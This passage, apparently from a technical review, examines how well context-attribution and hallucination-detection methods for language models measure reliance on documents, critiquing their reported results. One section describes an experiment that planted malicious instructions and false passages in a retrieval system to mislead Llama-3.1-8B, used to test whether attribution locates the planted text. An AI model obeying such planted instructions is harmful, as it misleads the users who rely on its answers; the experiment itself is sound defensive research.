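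Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods from other groups. ContextCite had the best LDS, and AttriBoT, a cheaper approximation of leave-one-out, had the best top-1 drop. They also measured the effect on accuracy as well as on probabilities. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 38% of the accuracy gained from the full context, and removing that passage lost 38% of the gain. For TracLLM's top passage, the figures were 50% and 75%. These numbers look noisy, because removing TracLLM's top three passages lost only 38%, about half as much as removing the top one. But they suggest that the highest-scored passage is often only part of what the model needed.

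### Learning which attention heads to trust

A model computes its attention weights anyway, so an attribution based on them needs no ablations. But some heads are much more informative than others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini a football report and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 focused on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the three goals he had scored. Two other heads focused on apparently unrelated words. Averaging over all heads mixes these signals.

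Their method, called AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head. The score of source i is

sᵢ = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · A_ℓh(i)

where A_ℓh(i) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to the tokens of source i, summed over those tokens and averaged over the tokens of the output. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 example texts and ran the model on 32 random ablations of each. They then adjusted θ until the scores predicted the effects of the ablations as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. After that, AT2 can score a new output from its attention weights alone, in less time than one more run of the model would take.

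On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well on both tests as fitting a new linear model to many ablations of each example. It beat average attention and gradients. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself, so an operator may not need task-specific training data.

AT2 requires white-box access. Its scores only predict how removing a passage would change the output. An attention head that usually carries useful information can attend to a passage without affecting the output in a given case, and AT2 would still attribute the output to that passage. An operator could check a sample of the scores by removing the passages and seeing how the output changes.

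### Gradients and searches through long contexts

Gradient saliency also avoids ablations. It calculates how sensitive the output's log-probability is to small changes in each input token's vector, then adds up these sensitivities over the tokens of each passage. Removing a passage is a large change, though, and a gradient describes only tiny ones. The gradient can therefore be close to zero for a passage whose removal would change the answer, or large for a token that matters little, such as a comma.

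TracLLM also uses ablations, but it narrows the search in stages. To find the five most influential passages in a context of 200, it divides them into eight groups of 25, scores each group, keeps the best five and splits each of those in half. It repeats this until each group contains one passage, which takes six rounds of scoring with at most ten groups per round. It can score the groups with Shapley values, which are estimated by adding the groups to the context in many random orders and averaging how much each group raises the output's probability. Because most orders provide little information about a given group, TracLLM averages only the largest gains, such as the top 20%.

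Wang and colleagues tested how well these methods find a known cause by planting text that made Llama-3.1-8B give a wrong answer. In one experiment, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in documents that averaged between about 10,600 and 18,400 words. In another, they added five false passages to the database of a RAG system that retrieved 50 passages per question. For each method, the table gives the share of its selected passages that contained planted text, as a range over three datasets.

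| Method | Instruction repeated in a long document | False passages in a RAG system |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05–0.08 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| Shapley values on single passages | 0.68–0.79 | 0.71–0.82 |
| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 0.78–0.89 |

Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left the other four in place. In an ideal fit, ContextCite would assign each of the five copies one sixteenth of the total effect, because a copy matters only when the random draw has removed the other four.

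Scoring each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM, and took about a hundredth of the time in the first experiment. TracLLM can combine several scoring methods, including this one. But the experiments favour this simple method, because each planted text was usually enough by itself to produce the wrong answer. It would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie, where neither text is enough by itself.

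### A stress test with irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested seven methods that score individual tokens, including AT2 and two based on gradients. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated essay and asked the model for the password. After checking that the model had answered correctly, they measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that went to the hidden sentence, the question and the opening instructions. Everything else was filler and should have scored close to zero.

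The methods gave most of the credit to the filler. With Llama-2-7B and 1,000 tokens of context, AT2 had the highest hit ratio of the existing methods, at 21%, compared with 11% for the simplest gradient method and 7.5% for giving every token equal credit. At 4,000 tokens, AT2 fell to 6.6%, the gradient method to 2.3% and equal credit to 1.9%. Much of the misplaced credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the". The researchers' own method, which searches for the smallest changes in attention that make the answer more likely, had a hit ratio of 42% at 1,000 tokens and 19% at 4,000. The test did not include ContextCite or TracLLM.

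The rankings can still be useful despite these results. The hit ratio falls as the filler grows, even if each filler token receives very little credit, because there are so many of them. With Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio fell from 20% at 1,000 tokens to 5.6% at 10,000. Over the same range, it went from nearly three times the ratio that equal credit would give to nearly eight times, so the relevant tokens stood out more from the average in the longer text.

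A second experiment supports this reading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from a set of long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about what was left. After they removed 90%, accuracy was 56% with AT2's scores and 41% with the simplest gradient method, but only 3.6% when the scores carried no information. Even a noisy ranking can therefore help a person decide what to read first. Treating the scores as percentages or adding them up by document is much riskier, because a long irrelevant document can have a higher total score than the one sentence that decided the answer.

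### Repeated evidence

Facts often appear more than once in real documents. A company's annual report may give the same profit in a chart, in the text beside it and in a summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, counted such copies in two benchmarks for questions about long illustrated documents. In one, 19.5% of the questions in the main sample needed a fact that also appeared outside the evidence the benchmark listed. In the other, 28% of questions had an unlisted passage or image that supplied a needed fact by itself. Copies were most common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions) and rare in tutorial slides (4%). A language model did the annotation, and two human reviewers found copies it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

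Yuan and colleagues then masked the evidence for questions that four models had answered correctly. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct when they masked only the listed region, but only 20% to 53% did when they masked every known copy. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers became wrong only when every known copy was masked. A monitor that removed one region at a time would have classified these answers as not depending on the document. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the gap between the two conditions is large for every model, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol.

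Removing one region shows whether the model needed that region, while removing every copy of a fact shows whether it needed the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read.

One response to the problem is to credit a passage only for what it adds to the rest of the context. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose such a score, RISE, in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. They compare the problem to asking for directions to a café. One person says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. They argue that if the traveller turns left, an explanation should give most of the credit to the first person and almost none to the second.

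Sengupta and colleagues' formula instead scores each passage by the information it adds about the output once all the other passages are known. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, because neither adds anything to the other. This keeps repetition from inflating a passage's importance, which was their aim. But a monitor that used the score to check grounding would, like leave-one-out, wrongly find no source for an answer that the context had stated twice.

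Masking all the copies of a fact together works better. Yuan and colleagues had software search for other places that stated the same fact, check them, and mask them along with the original. In three models, this closed 78% of the gap in answer survival between masking one region and masking every copy that annotators had found. A simpler rule, which masked every region containing a key phrase, reduced how often answers survived by at least as much, but it hid three times as much of the document, which makes it harder to tell which part mattered.

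### From a ranking to a verdict

An attribution method always ranks some passage first, even if the context had almost no influence on the output. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B had a Wikipedia article about Sir Robert Askin, an Australian politician, in its context and correctly answered that he belonged to the Liberal Party. ContextCite ranked first a sentence that calls him the first premier of New South Wales from that party. A user who saw only the ranking would think the answer was well grounded. But the sentence scored only 0.0391, which means that including it raised the odds of the output by about 4%. The second-ranked sentence, about a freeway plan, scored 0.0127, and the next two scored zero. Rescaling these scores to add up to 100% would give the first sentence about 75%.

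Such low scores have two plausible explanations. The model may have learned Askin's party in training, or the article may have mentioned the party so often that no single sentence mattered. If the warranty appeared in eight passages, ContextCite would, in an ideal fit, give each passage a score of about 0.04, even though the answer depended entirely on the context. Removing the whole context would distinguish the two cases, because the answer's probability would stay high if the model could answer from training and fall sharply if it could not. An attribution is therefore much more informative when it is reported with the total effect of the context.

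The size of the scores depends on the length of the output and on the model, so a fixed threshold would not solve the problem. The top sentence for one news summary scored 34.3. For a short answer about the musician Steven Wilson, the top score was 1.82 with Llama-3-8B and 7.96 with the larger Llama-3-70B, although the two models gave nearly the same answer.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could reveal that a model had already learned a passage's content. They trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from that collection and three that were new to the models. Attribution scores separated the two kinds of passage no better than chance. Training also changed the rankings a lot. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the rankings before and after training was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 would mean no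 change.

They regard this as a failure of attribution, because a passage that supports an answer should keep its score even if the model already knows the fact. That is reasonable for a user who wants to find evidence. But a low score is still a faithful attribution if the passage did not change the output, although the user can't tell from it whether the passage was irrelevant or redundant.

This ambiguity matters for any program that acts on a low score. Yuan and colleagues discuss a system called EVICT, which masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking does not change it. Its developers list duplicated evidence as a case where the check gives the wrong signal. They also advise against using it for questions about charts, because most of the answers that stayed the same after masking were correct.

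A passage can score high even when the model misread it, as in the RAGTruth answer about ultrasounds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found indirect evidence that such misreadings are fairly common. They had Llama-3-8B answer questions again using only the sentences that scored highest for its first answer. Its F1 score, which measures how closely an answer matches the reference, rose by up to 3.1% on HotpotQA, whose questions each need more than one document, and by up to 1.3% on Natural Questions. The model had already used those sentences the first time, so the improvement suggests that other text had sometimes distracted it from what they said.

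A model can get an answer wrong by overlooking one word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a problem in which 20% of a dance class of 20 students take contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz. The model took 25% of all 20 students and got the final answer wrong. When the researchers increased its attention to "remaining", it answered correctly. The same method fixed 45 of 50 problems that they had chosen because the model had overlooked a key word. Sentence-level attribution would probably have missed the error in the dance problem, because the original answer did depend on the right sentence.

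Catching misreadings requires comparing the output with the passages that influenced it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues automated this comparison. They had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and turned each answer into a full statement. They then used ContextCite, with 256 runs, to find the most influential sentences. They gave the model only those sentences (or, for HotpotQA, the short documents that contained them), asked whether the statement followed, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Compared with asking the same question about the full context, this raised the AUROC for identifying correct answers by up to 5.0% on HotpotQA and 4.8% on Natural Questions.

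The gains were consistent for small selections, but AUROCs were still modest, at roughly 0.56 to 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.66 to 0.74 on Natural Questions. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, which can differ from whether the context supported it. Attribution only selected the text, and the model still had to judge whether that text supported the answer. The same small model wrote and checked the answers, so it could easily repeat its own misreading.

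## Can reliance be read from the model's internals as it writes?

Ablations and most attribution methods examine an answer after the model has finished it, and many need extra runs. Reading the same information from activations the model already computes would be more convenient. Researchers first tried this on translation systems, where the context is the source sentence. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divides the influence on each translated word between the source sentence and the words already written. A translation unrelated to its source should show a low source share. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) confirmed this with a second method, ALTI+, but only for errors that it provoked by inserting a meaningless token.

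Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on naturally occurring errors. They used 3,415 professionally labelled German-to-English translations, of which 323 were wholly or largely invented, or repeated words by mistake. For detecting fully invented translations, the source share had an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.94 for the average log-probability of the words. At a threshold that caught 90% of these translations, 67% of the source share's flags were correct, against 31% for log-probability. For all 323 errors, the two AUROCs were nearly equal (0.85 against 0.83). Dale and colleagues suggest this is because the score averages over words, and a half-invented translation still depends on its source for the other half. In *Lookback Lens* (2024), Chuang, Qiu and colleagues applied a similar idea to general language models.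 For each attention head, they computed the share of attention on the context rather than on the model's own earlier words, then trained a simple classifier on those shares.

### How a model chooses between context and memory

Most later detectors subtract a measure of input reliance from a measure of prior reliance, which assumes that the two compete. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) reviews several groups' attempts to find this competition in the attention heads. Two groups found heads that promote the context's answer and heads that promote the remembered one, but adjusting those heads gave only limited control over which answer the model gave. A third group had more success by switching off a selected set of heads.

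Minder and colleagues looked for a single mechanism that controls whether a model answers from its context or from its prior knowledge. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement ("The capital of France is London"), an instruction to follow or ignore it, and a question, and fine-tuned the model until it usually followed either instruction. Then they ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the attention layers' outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to flip the answer. The context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

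They then searched the residual stream after layer 16 for one direction that carries this choice. If h is the model's vector and u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the intervention removes whatever h already has along u and puts in a fixed amount c:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + c·u

Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the context, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory. With no instruction in the prompt, the fine-tuned model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the instruction. The same direction worked on the ordinary instruction-tuned model (73%), but it failed completely on the base model unless the prompt included worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

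This is good evidence that something inside these models controls the choice. But the experiments used false statements with short answers, and the switch worked better when the model could copy the answer than when the context only changed one step of a calculation. The experiments also used the direction to control the choice, not to detect it. A summary that exaggerates its source is not a choice between two ready answers, and these experiments don't show that the position along u would reveal the exaggeration.

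### Copying heads and feed-forward layers

ReDeEP, the detector of Sun and colleagues, measures the two sources separately. For the context it uses copying heads. At each token t and for each head h in layer l, it

1. selects the 10% of context tokens to which the head pays most attention;
2. averages their final-layer vectors into one vector e;
3. compares e with the final-layer vector x at the current token.

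The result is the external context score, a cosine similarity:

Eₗₕ(t) = e·x / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

For the prior it uses the feed-forward layers. The logit lens gives the distribution q over words just before a feed-forward layer and just after it, and the parametric knowledge score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two:

Pₗ(t) = JSD( q(before layer l) ‖ q(after layer l) )

The hallucination score of a token combines them over a chosen set F of feed-forward layers and a chosen set A of copying heads:

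H(t) = α · Σ_{l in F} Pₗ(t) − β · Σ_{(l,h) in A} Eₗₕ(t)

The score of a response is the average of its tokens' scores. A second version works on chunks of text instead of tokens. For each chunk of the response, it finds the chunk of the document that the response chunk attends to most. It then compares the two using a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning.

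Sun and colleagues based the design on Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth. In 1,006 of its 1,024 attention heads, the context score was higher on average for faithful responses than for unfaithful ones. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, with a correlation of 0.41. The later feed-forward layers changed the predicted words more when the response was unfaithful. (*FACTUM*, a 2026 detector for false citations, rests on the contrary finding that correct citations draw more on parametric knowledge.)

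They also replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability of the faithful responses much more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did. So these parts of the model matter for writing a faithful response. But the tests don't establish that the two scores measure where an answer came from, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

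The context score measures resemblance between the answer and the document. If the model answers "two years" from memory and the document also gives two years, a copying head will probably attend to that phrase, and the score will be high even though the document didn't change the answer. This is an advantage for a faithfulness detector, because the document does support the answer. The score is therefore closer to a check that the document supports the answer than to a measure of how much the document influenced it.

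Another comes from a comparison by Sun and colleagues, who picked out faithful responses to questions that the model could also answer correctly without the documents. The parametric knowledge score was lower for these than for unfaithful responses, though one might expect it to be high if it measured the use of stored facts. Sun and colleagues took this as support for their account, since the model was using the context well. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, in which the late layers change the prediction most when the model is unsure what to write. The score would then overlap with ordinary measures of uncertainty.

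Using GPT-4o as a judge, Sun and colleagues checked which part of the document Llama-2-7B was attending to while it wrote unfaithful passages. In 77.5% of cases it was the relevant part, but the model lost or overrode the information there. Detectors that measure only attention, like *Lookback Lens*, would probably miss this kind of failure.

On RAGTruth, the chunk version of ReDeEP reached an AUROC of 0.75 with Llama-2-7B, 0.82 with Llama-2-13B and 0.73 with Llama-3-8B. On Dolly, a set of summaries, questions and extraction tasks with accurate documents, it reached 0.79, 0.84 and 0.74 with the same three models. The token version was about as good on RAGTruth but worse on Dolly, at 0.67 to 0.72. Most of the token version's performance on RAGTruth came from the context score, which alone reached 0.72, 0.80 and 0.73.

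These results depend on tuning. Sun and colleagues fixed α at 1 and used labelled examples to choose β (the weight on the context score), the number of heads and the number of layers separately for each model and dataset. For the chunk version with Llama-2-13B, the best β was 1.8 on RAGTruth and 0.2 on Dolly, a ninefold difference between two datasets of similar tasks. An operator who applied settings tuned on one dataset to another could get considerably worse results than those published.

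*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) tries to improve both scores by replacing distributions over words with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Sampling many answers is slow, so Wang trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate the entropy from a single hidden state. The prior score becomes the change in estimated entropy across a feed-forward layer, and the context score compares the current token's entropy with that of the tokens it attends to. Across three models and two datasets, AUROC changed by −0.0005 to +0.025 relative to ReDeEP. Accuracy changed by −1.2 to +2.8 percentage points, which does not support the 3% to 10% improvement that Wang claims in the introduction.

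### A random document and a late decision

LUMINA avoids choosing heads and layers. Yeh and colleagues measure input reliance by running the finished response through the model twice, once with the real documents d and once with random ones d′. At each token they compare the two predicted distributions with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which takes into account how similar the words are. With the version they chose, it simplifies to

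E(t) = ½ ‖m − m′‖², where m = Σᵥ p(v | d) · êᵥ and m′ = Σᵥ p(v | d′) · êᵥ

Here êᵥ is the model's embedding of token v, scaled to length 1. So m is the average embedding of the next token with the real documents, and m′ is the average with the random ones. The method uses only the 100 most probable tokens to save time.

Like the KL divergence, this score measures the size of a shift but not its direction. It also tends to be smaller when the shift is between similar words. Number words tend to have similar embeddings, so a document that changes the prediction from "two" to "three" would usually give a smaller E than one that changes it from "two" to "Paris", even though confusing two with three would be a serious error in a warranty.

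For the prior, LUMINA measures how late in the layers the prediction settles. Let p_L be the final probability of the most likely next token, pₗ its probability under the logit lens after layer l, and Hₗ the entropy of the whole distribution at that layer, which is high when the model is undecided. The score, which Yeh and colleagues call the information processing rate, is

R(t) = Σₗ l · (1 − min(pₗ / p_L, 1)) / Σₗ (l / Hₗ)

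with both sums over every layer except the last. The numerator adds up how far each layer still is from the final answer, and later layers count more. Suppose there are four such layers and the final probability is 0.8. If the early readings are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the numerator is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5. If they are 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, it is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 8. The denominator is small when the intermediate layers are undecided, which raises the score further. LUMINA multiplies R by the probability of the token that the model actually wrote, divided by the probability of the most likely one. The result is the internal score I, and the hallucination score is

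H(t) = 0.5 · I(t) − 0.5 · E(t)

Researchers assume that a late decision means the model used stored knowledge, but late layers could also be processing the meaning of a difficult passage. Yeh and colleagues objected that Sun and colleagues had never checked whether their scores reflected the model's actual use of each source. Yeh's group therefore ran four tests, each checking a condition that should hold if the scores do reflect that use.

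| What should be true | t-statistic across four models |
|---|---|
| The context score is higher for answers written with documents than without | 73 to 94 |
| The context score is higher for summaries than for answers to questions | 6 to 28 |
| The internal score is higher without documents than with them | 91 to 109 |
| The internal score is higher for descriptions of businesses than for summaries | 8 to 16 |

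All four held in every model, with p below 0.001. But each test used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make a tiny difference statistically significant. If the tokens were split evenly, a t-statistic of 6 would correspond to a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and a random token from a summary would have a higher context score than a random token from an answer only about 51% of the time. Tokens from the same response are also not independent, which inflates the statistic. The tests with and without documents show much larger differences and are more convincing, but they establish only that the scores respond to the presence of documents. They don't show that, when documents are present, the scores distinguish answers that used them from answers that didn't.

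The next table gives AUROCs from the LUMINA paper, including those from its own run of ReDeEP. LN-Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, adjusted for response length. HalluRAG is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles and has no responses from Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset and detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth: LUMINA | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
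| RAGTruth: ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth: LN-Entropy | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| HalluRAG: LUMINA | 0.92 | 0.92 | – | 0.99 |
| HalluRAG: ReDeEP | 0.68 | 0.76 | – | 0.79 |
| HalluRAG: LN-Entropy | 0.91 | 0.78 | – | 0.92 |

The HalluRAG figures are high but rest on very few examples. The precision values that Yeh and colleagues report imply a test set of about 79 answers per model, 10 to 20 of them unfaithful. For Mistral-7B, the 10 unfaithful and 69 faithful answers form 690 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.99 means that LUMINA ranked about seven of them in the wrong order. A few different answers could noticeably change the result. LN-Entropy, which does not treat the documents as a separate source, was nearly as good as LUMINA for one of the three models.

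Yeh and colleagues also compared LUMINA with SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's hidden states to recognize unfaithful responses without separating the influence of context from that of the prior. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA scored 0.65 with Llama-2-7B, 0.83 with Llama-2-13B and 0.81 with Mistral-7B. LUMINA scored higher with both Llama models and lower with Mistral-7B. LUMINA has the advantage of needing no labelled training data, but measuring the two sources separately did not consistently give better results than SAPLMA.

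Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 50 hallucinations that LUMINA missed and 50 false alarms by cause. GPT-5 attributed 64% of the missed hallucinations to summarization. Summaries generally get low hallucination scores because most of their content does come from the article, and one invented detail hardly changes the average over a long summary, much as in the half-invented translations. GPT-5 attributed 24% of the false alarms to documents too vague or irrelevant to answer the question, which left the model to say so or fall back on what it knew. Yeh and colleagues conclude that it would be better to evaluate detectors separately on each task.

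### Directions that barely affect the words

DarkLens, from October 2026, looks for input reliance in the directions of the model's vector space that barely affect its word scores. The vector has 4,096 numbers in a typical 8-billion-parameter model, and the unembedding matrix turns it into word scores. The singular value decomposition of that matrix lists the directions from strongest to weakest effect on the scores. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) calls the last 5% of them, 205 out of 4,096, the dark space, following earlier work by Nicola Cancedda. The logit lens barely registers anything stored there. Cancedda had found that the first token of a text lies almost entirely in the dark space, where many attention heads can direct unneeded attention to it without disturbing the output. It was unclear what the dark space did at later tokens.

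Kuleshova and colleagues propose that it helps the model use its context. Their dark matter ratio is the length of the part of the vector h that lies in the dark space, divided by the length of the whole vector:

DMR(h) = ‖P_dark · h‖ / ‖h‖

P_dark is the matrix that keeps the dark part of a vector and removes the rest. If the vector has length 10 and its dark part has length 3, the ratio is 0.3. DarkLens takes this ratio at one layer as the context score, and reuses ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score:

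H(t) = α · Σ_{l in F} Pₗ(t) − β · DMR(t)

The response's score is again the average over its tokens. Both parts come from the hidden states of a single run, without a second document or stored attention maps.

The size of a nearly invisible component has no obvious connection to reliance on a document, so the claim that it measures reliance depends on three interventions. Kuleshova and colleagues left the first token unchanged in all three to avoid simply disrupting its known role.

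The first used random sequences of 64 tokens, each written out twice. A model normally predicts the second half almost perfectly by copying from the first. The experimenters swapped the dark parts of the vectors between different sequences, in four neighbouring layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, swaps starting at any layer from 4 to 20 cut copying accuracy nearly to zero.

Any damage to a model might harm copying, so they needed a control. They took directions from the middle of the list and swapped enough of them to match the dark swap's damage to ordinary text prediction, measured on Wikipedia articles. These control swaps left most of Qwen3-8B's copying intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dark swap did less harm, but still more than the control when measured by accuracy.

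The second intervention compared questions that need the context with questions that need memory. Each question of the first kind came with a passage containing a false answer, such as "Gyanendra of Nepal" as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee, and counted as a success if the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than its own. The second kind were yes-or-no questions about cities, sports and celebrities, with no passage. This time the experimenters shuffled the dark parts among the positions of the same text. The table gives the share of successes when they did this in layers 20 to 23.

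| Model and questions | No change | Dark directions shuffled | Control directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, passage (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory (three sets) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passage (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, passage (ConflictQA) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
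| Llama-3.1-8B, memory (three sets) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the dark directions nearly eliminated the model's use of the passage on NQ-Swap but barely affected memory, while the control harmed memory more. The effect in Llama-3.1-8B was in the same direction but small, especially on ConflictQA.

Kuleshova and colleagues also tracked a third answer to each NQ-Swap question, a plausible name that appeared neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. When they disrupted the dark space, this name became more probable by almost the same amount as the remembered answer. The model seemed to stop using the passage and fall back on any plausible answer. So the dark space appears to help the model use context but, unlike the direction that Minder and colleagues found, it does not appear to control whether the model follows context or memory.

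The third intervention changed the size of the dark part instead of its content, which is the most direct test of a score based on size. Kuleshova and colleagues multiplied the dark part by 1 + a and everything else by 1 − a, then restored the vector to its original length. Enlarging the dark part made both models follow the passages more often, and shrinking it made them follow the passages less often. In Llama-3.1-8B the gain peaked at about a = 0.2 and then declined, perhaps because larger changes produced vectors unlike any the model normally computes. Enlarging the control directions had little effect in Qwen3-8B but made Llama-3.1-8B follow the passages less often. Kuleshova and colleagues explain the Llama result by noting that enlarging the control directions shrinks all the others, including the dark ones.

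They say they don't know how the dark space does this, but the ratio depends on these particular directions to work as a detector. When they computed it with middle or random directions instead, its AUROC fell to near chance.

### Why the same detectors scored lower in another test

Kuleshova and colleagues ran DarkLens, ReDeEP, LUMINA and ten other methods on the same data. They used the questions (from MS MARCO) and news summaries (from CNN/DM) in RAGTruth, and one-sentence news summaries from XSum. MaxProb, the simplest method in their table, uses only the probability of the response.

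| Data | Model | DarkLens | ReDeEP | LUMINA | MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| MS MARCO | Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| CNN/DM | Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| CNN/DM | Llama-2-13B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
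| XSum | Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| XSum | Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| XSum | Llama-2-13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| XSum | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| XSum | Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| XSum | Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

LUMINA's score fell from 0.86 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B to 0.70 on the questions and 0.54 on the news summaries. ReDeEP's fell from 0.82 to 0.66 and 0.57. Developers often run rival methods less carefully than their own, which may explain part of the drop. The test itself is probably the larger cause, because Yeh and colleagues came within about 0.01 of the original results for ReDeEP's token version when they ran the method on all of RAGTruth.

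The most important difference is probably that the earlier papers give one figure for all of RAGTruth, while Kuleshova and colleagues score each task separately and leave out the business descriptions. Unsupported claims are much more common in those descriptions, appearing in 68.6% of them against about 30% of other responses. If each task supplied a third of the responses, a detector that flagged every business description without examining its content would catch 53% of the unfaithful responses and wrongly flag 18% of the faithful ones, for an AUROC of about 0.68. Yeh and colleagues' tests show that LUMINA's internal score is higher for business descriptions than for summaries, so some of its success on the combined data may come from telling the tasks apart. That would not help an operator whose system only writes summaries.

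The methods were also tuned differently, with LUMINA run on its standard settings and DarkLens and ReDeEP tuned on 40% of the labelled data. For a model with 32 layers, the DarkLens search covers 122,880 combinations of settings. For operators without labelled data, Kuleshova and colleagues suggest defaults, such as reading the ratio about 80% of the way through the layers.

Many gaps in the table are also too small to trust. Kuleshova and colleagues split the data in five different ways, and the standard deviation of a method's AUROC across splits was typically 0.02 to 0.08. DarkLens had the highest average on most rows, but LN-Entropy did better on two, with 0.63 for Llama-2-7B on CNN/DM and 0.69 for Mistral-7B on XSum.

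The MaxProb result is awkward for the whole approach. On the MS MARCO questions, MaxProb beat ReDeEP with all three models and came within 0.05 of DarkLens. In its usual form, MaxProb sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so long responses look worse than short ones. Perplexity uses the average instead, and its AUROCs on the same questions were only 0.64, 0.48 and 0.46. This suggests that MaxProb was largely detecting length, which helps because a longer answer contains more claims and so more chances of an unsupported one. A reliance score that averages over tokens doesn't have this advantage, and it would be useful to know how much such a score adds once length is taken into account.

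Combining the two sources also added little. On MS MARCO, the dark matter ratio alone did as well as the full detector (AUROCs of 0.77, 0.72 and 0.72). On XSum, adding the parametric score raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.71 with Gemma-3-4B and made no difference with Qwen3-8B. With Llama-3.1-8B, the parametric score alone matched the combination, at 0.65. LUMINA gained more from combining its scores, at least when the RAGTruth tasks were pooled.

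A monitor with an AUROC of 0.71 would raise many false alarms if it were set to catch most unfaithful responses. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful responses follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the unfaithful responses means also flagging about half of the faithful ones. In the XSum data, 24% of Qwen3-8B's summaries were unfaithful, so about one flag in three would be correct.

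### Reading one model through another

All these measurements come from small open models, and none of the studies used the internals of a model larger than 13 billion parameters to check that model's own answers. The strongest commercial models are far larger, and it is unknown whether the same heads, layers and directions would be informative in them.

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computed ReDeEP's two scores in Qwen3-0.6B on questions about companies' financial reports. Unfaithful responses again had lower context scores and higher late-layer parametric scores. But the heads whose scores tracked faithfulness tended to be copying heads in Llama-2-7B and not in Qwen3-0.6B. So instead of choosing heads by type, *InterpDetect* trained a classifier on the scores from every head and layer, 476 in all.

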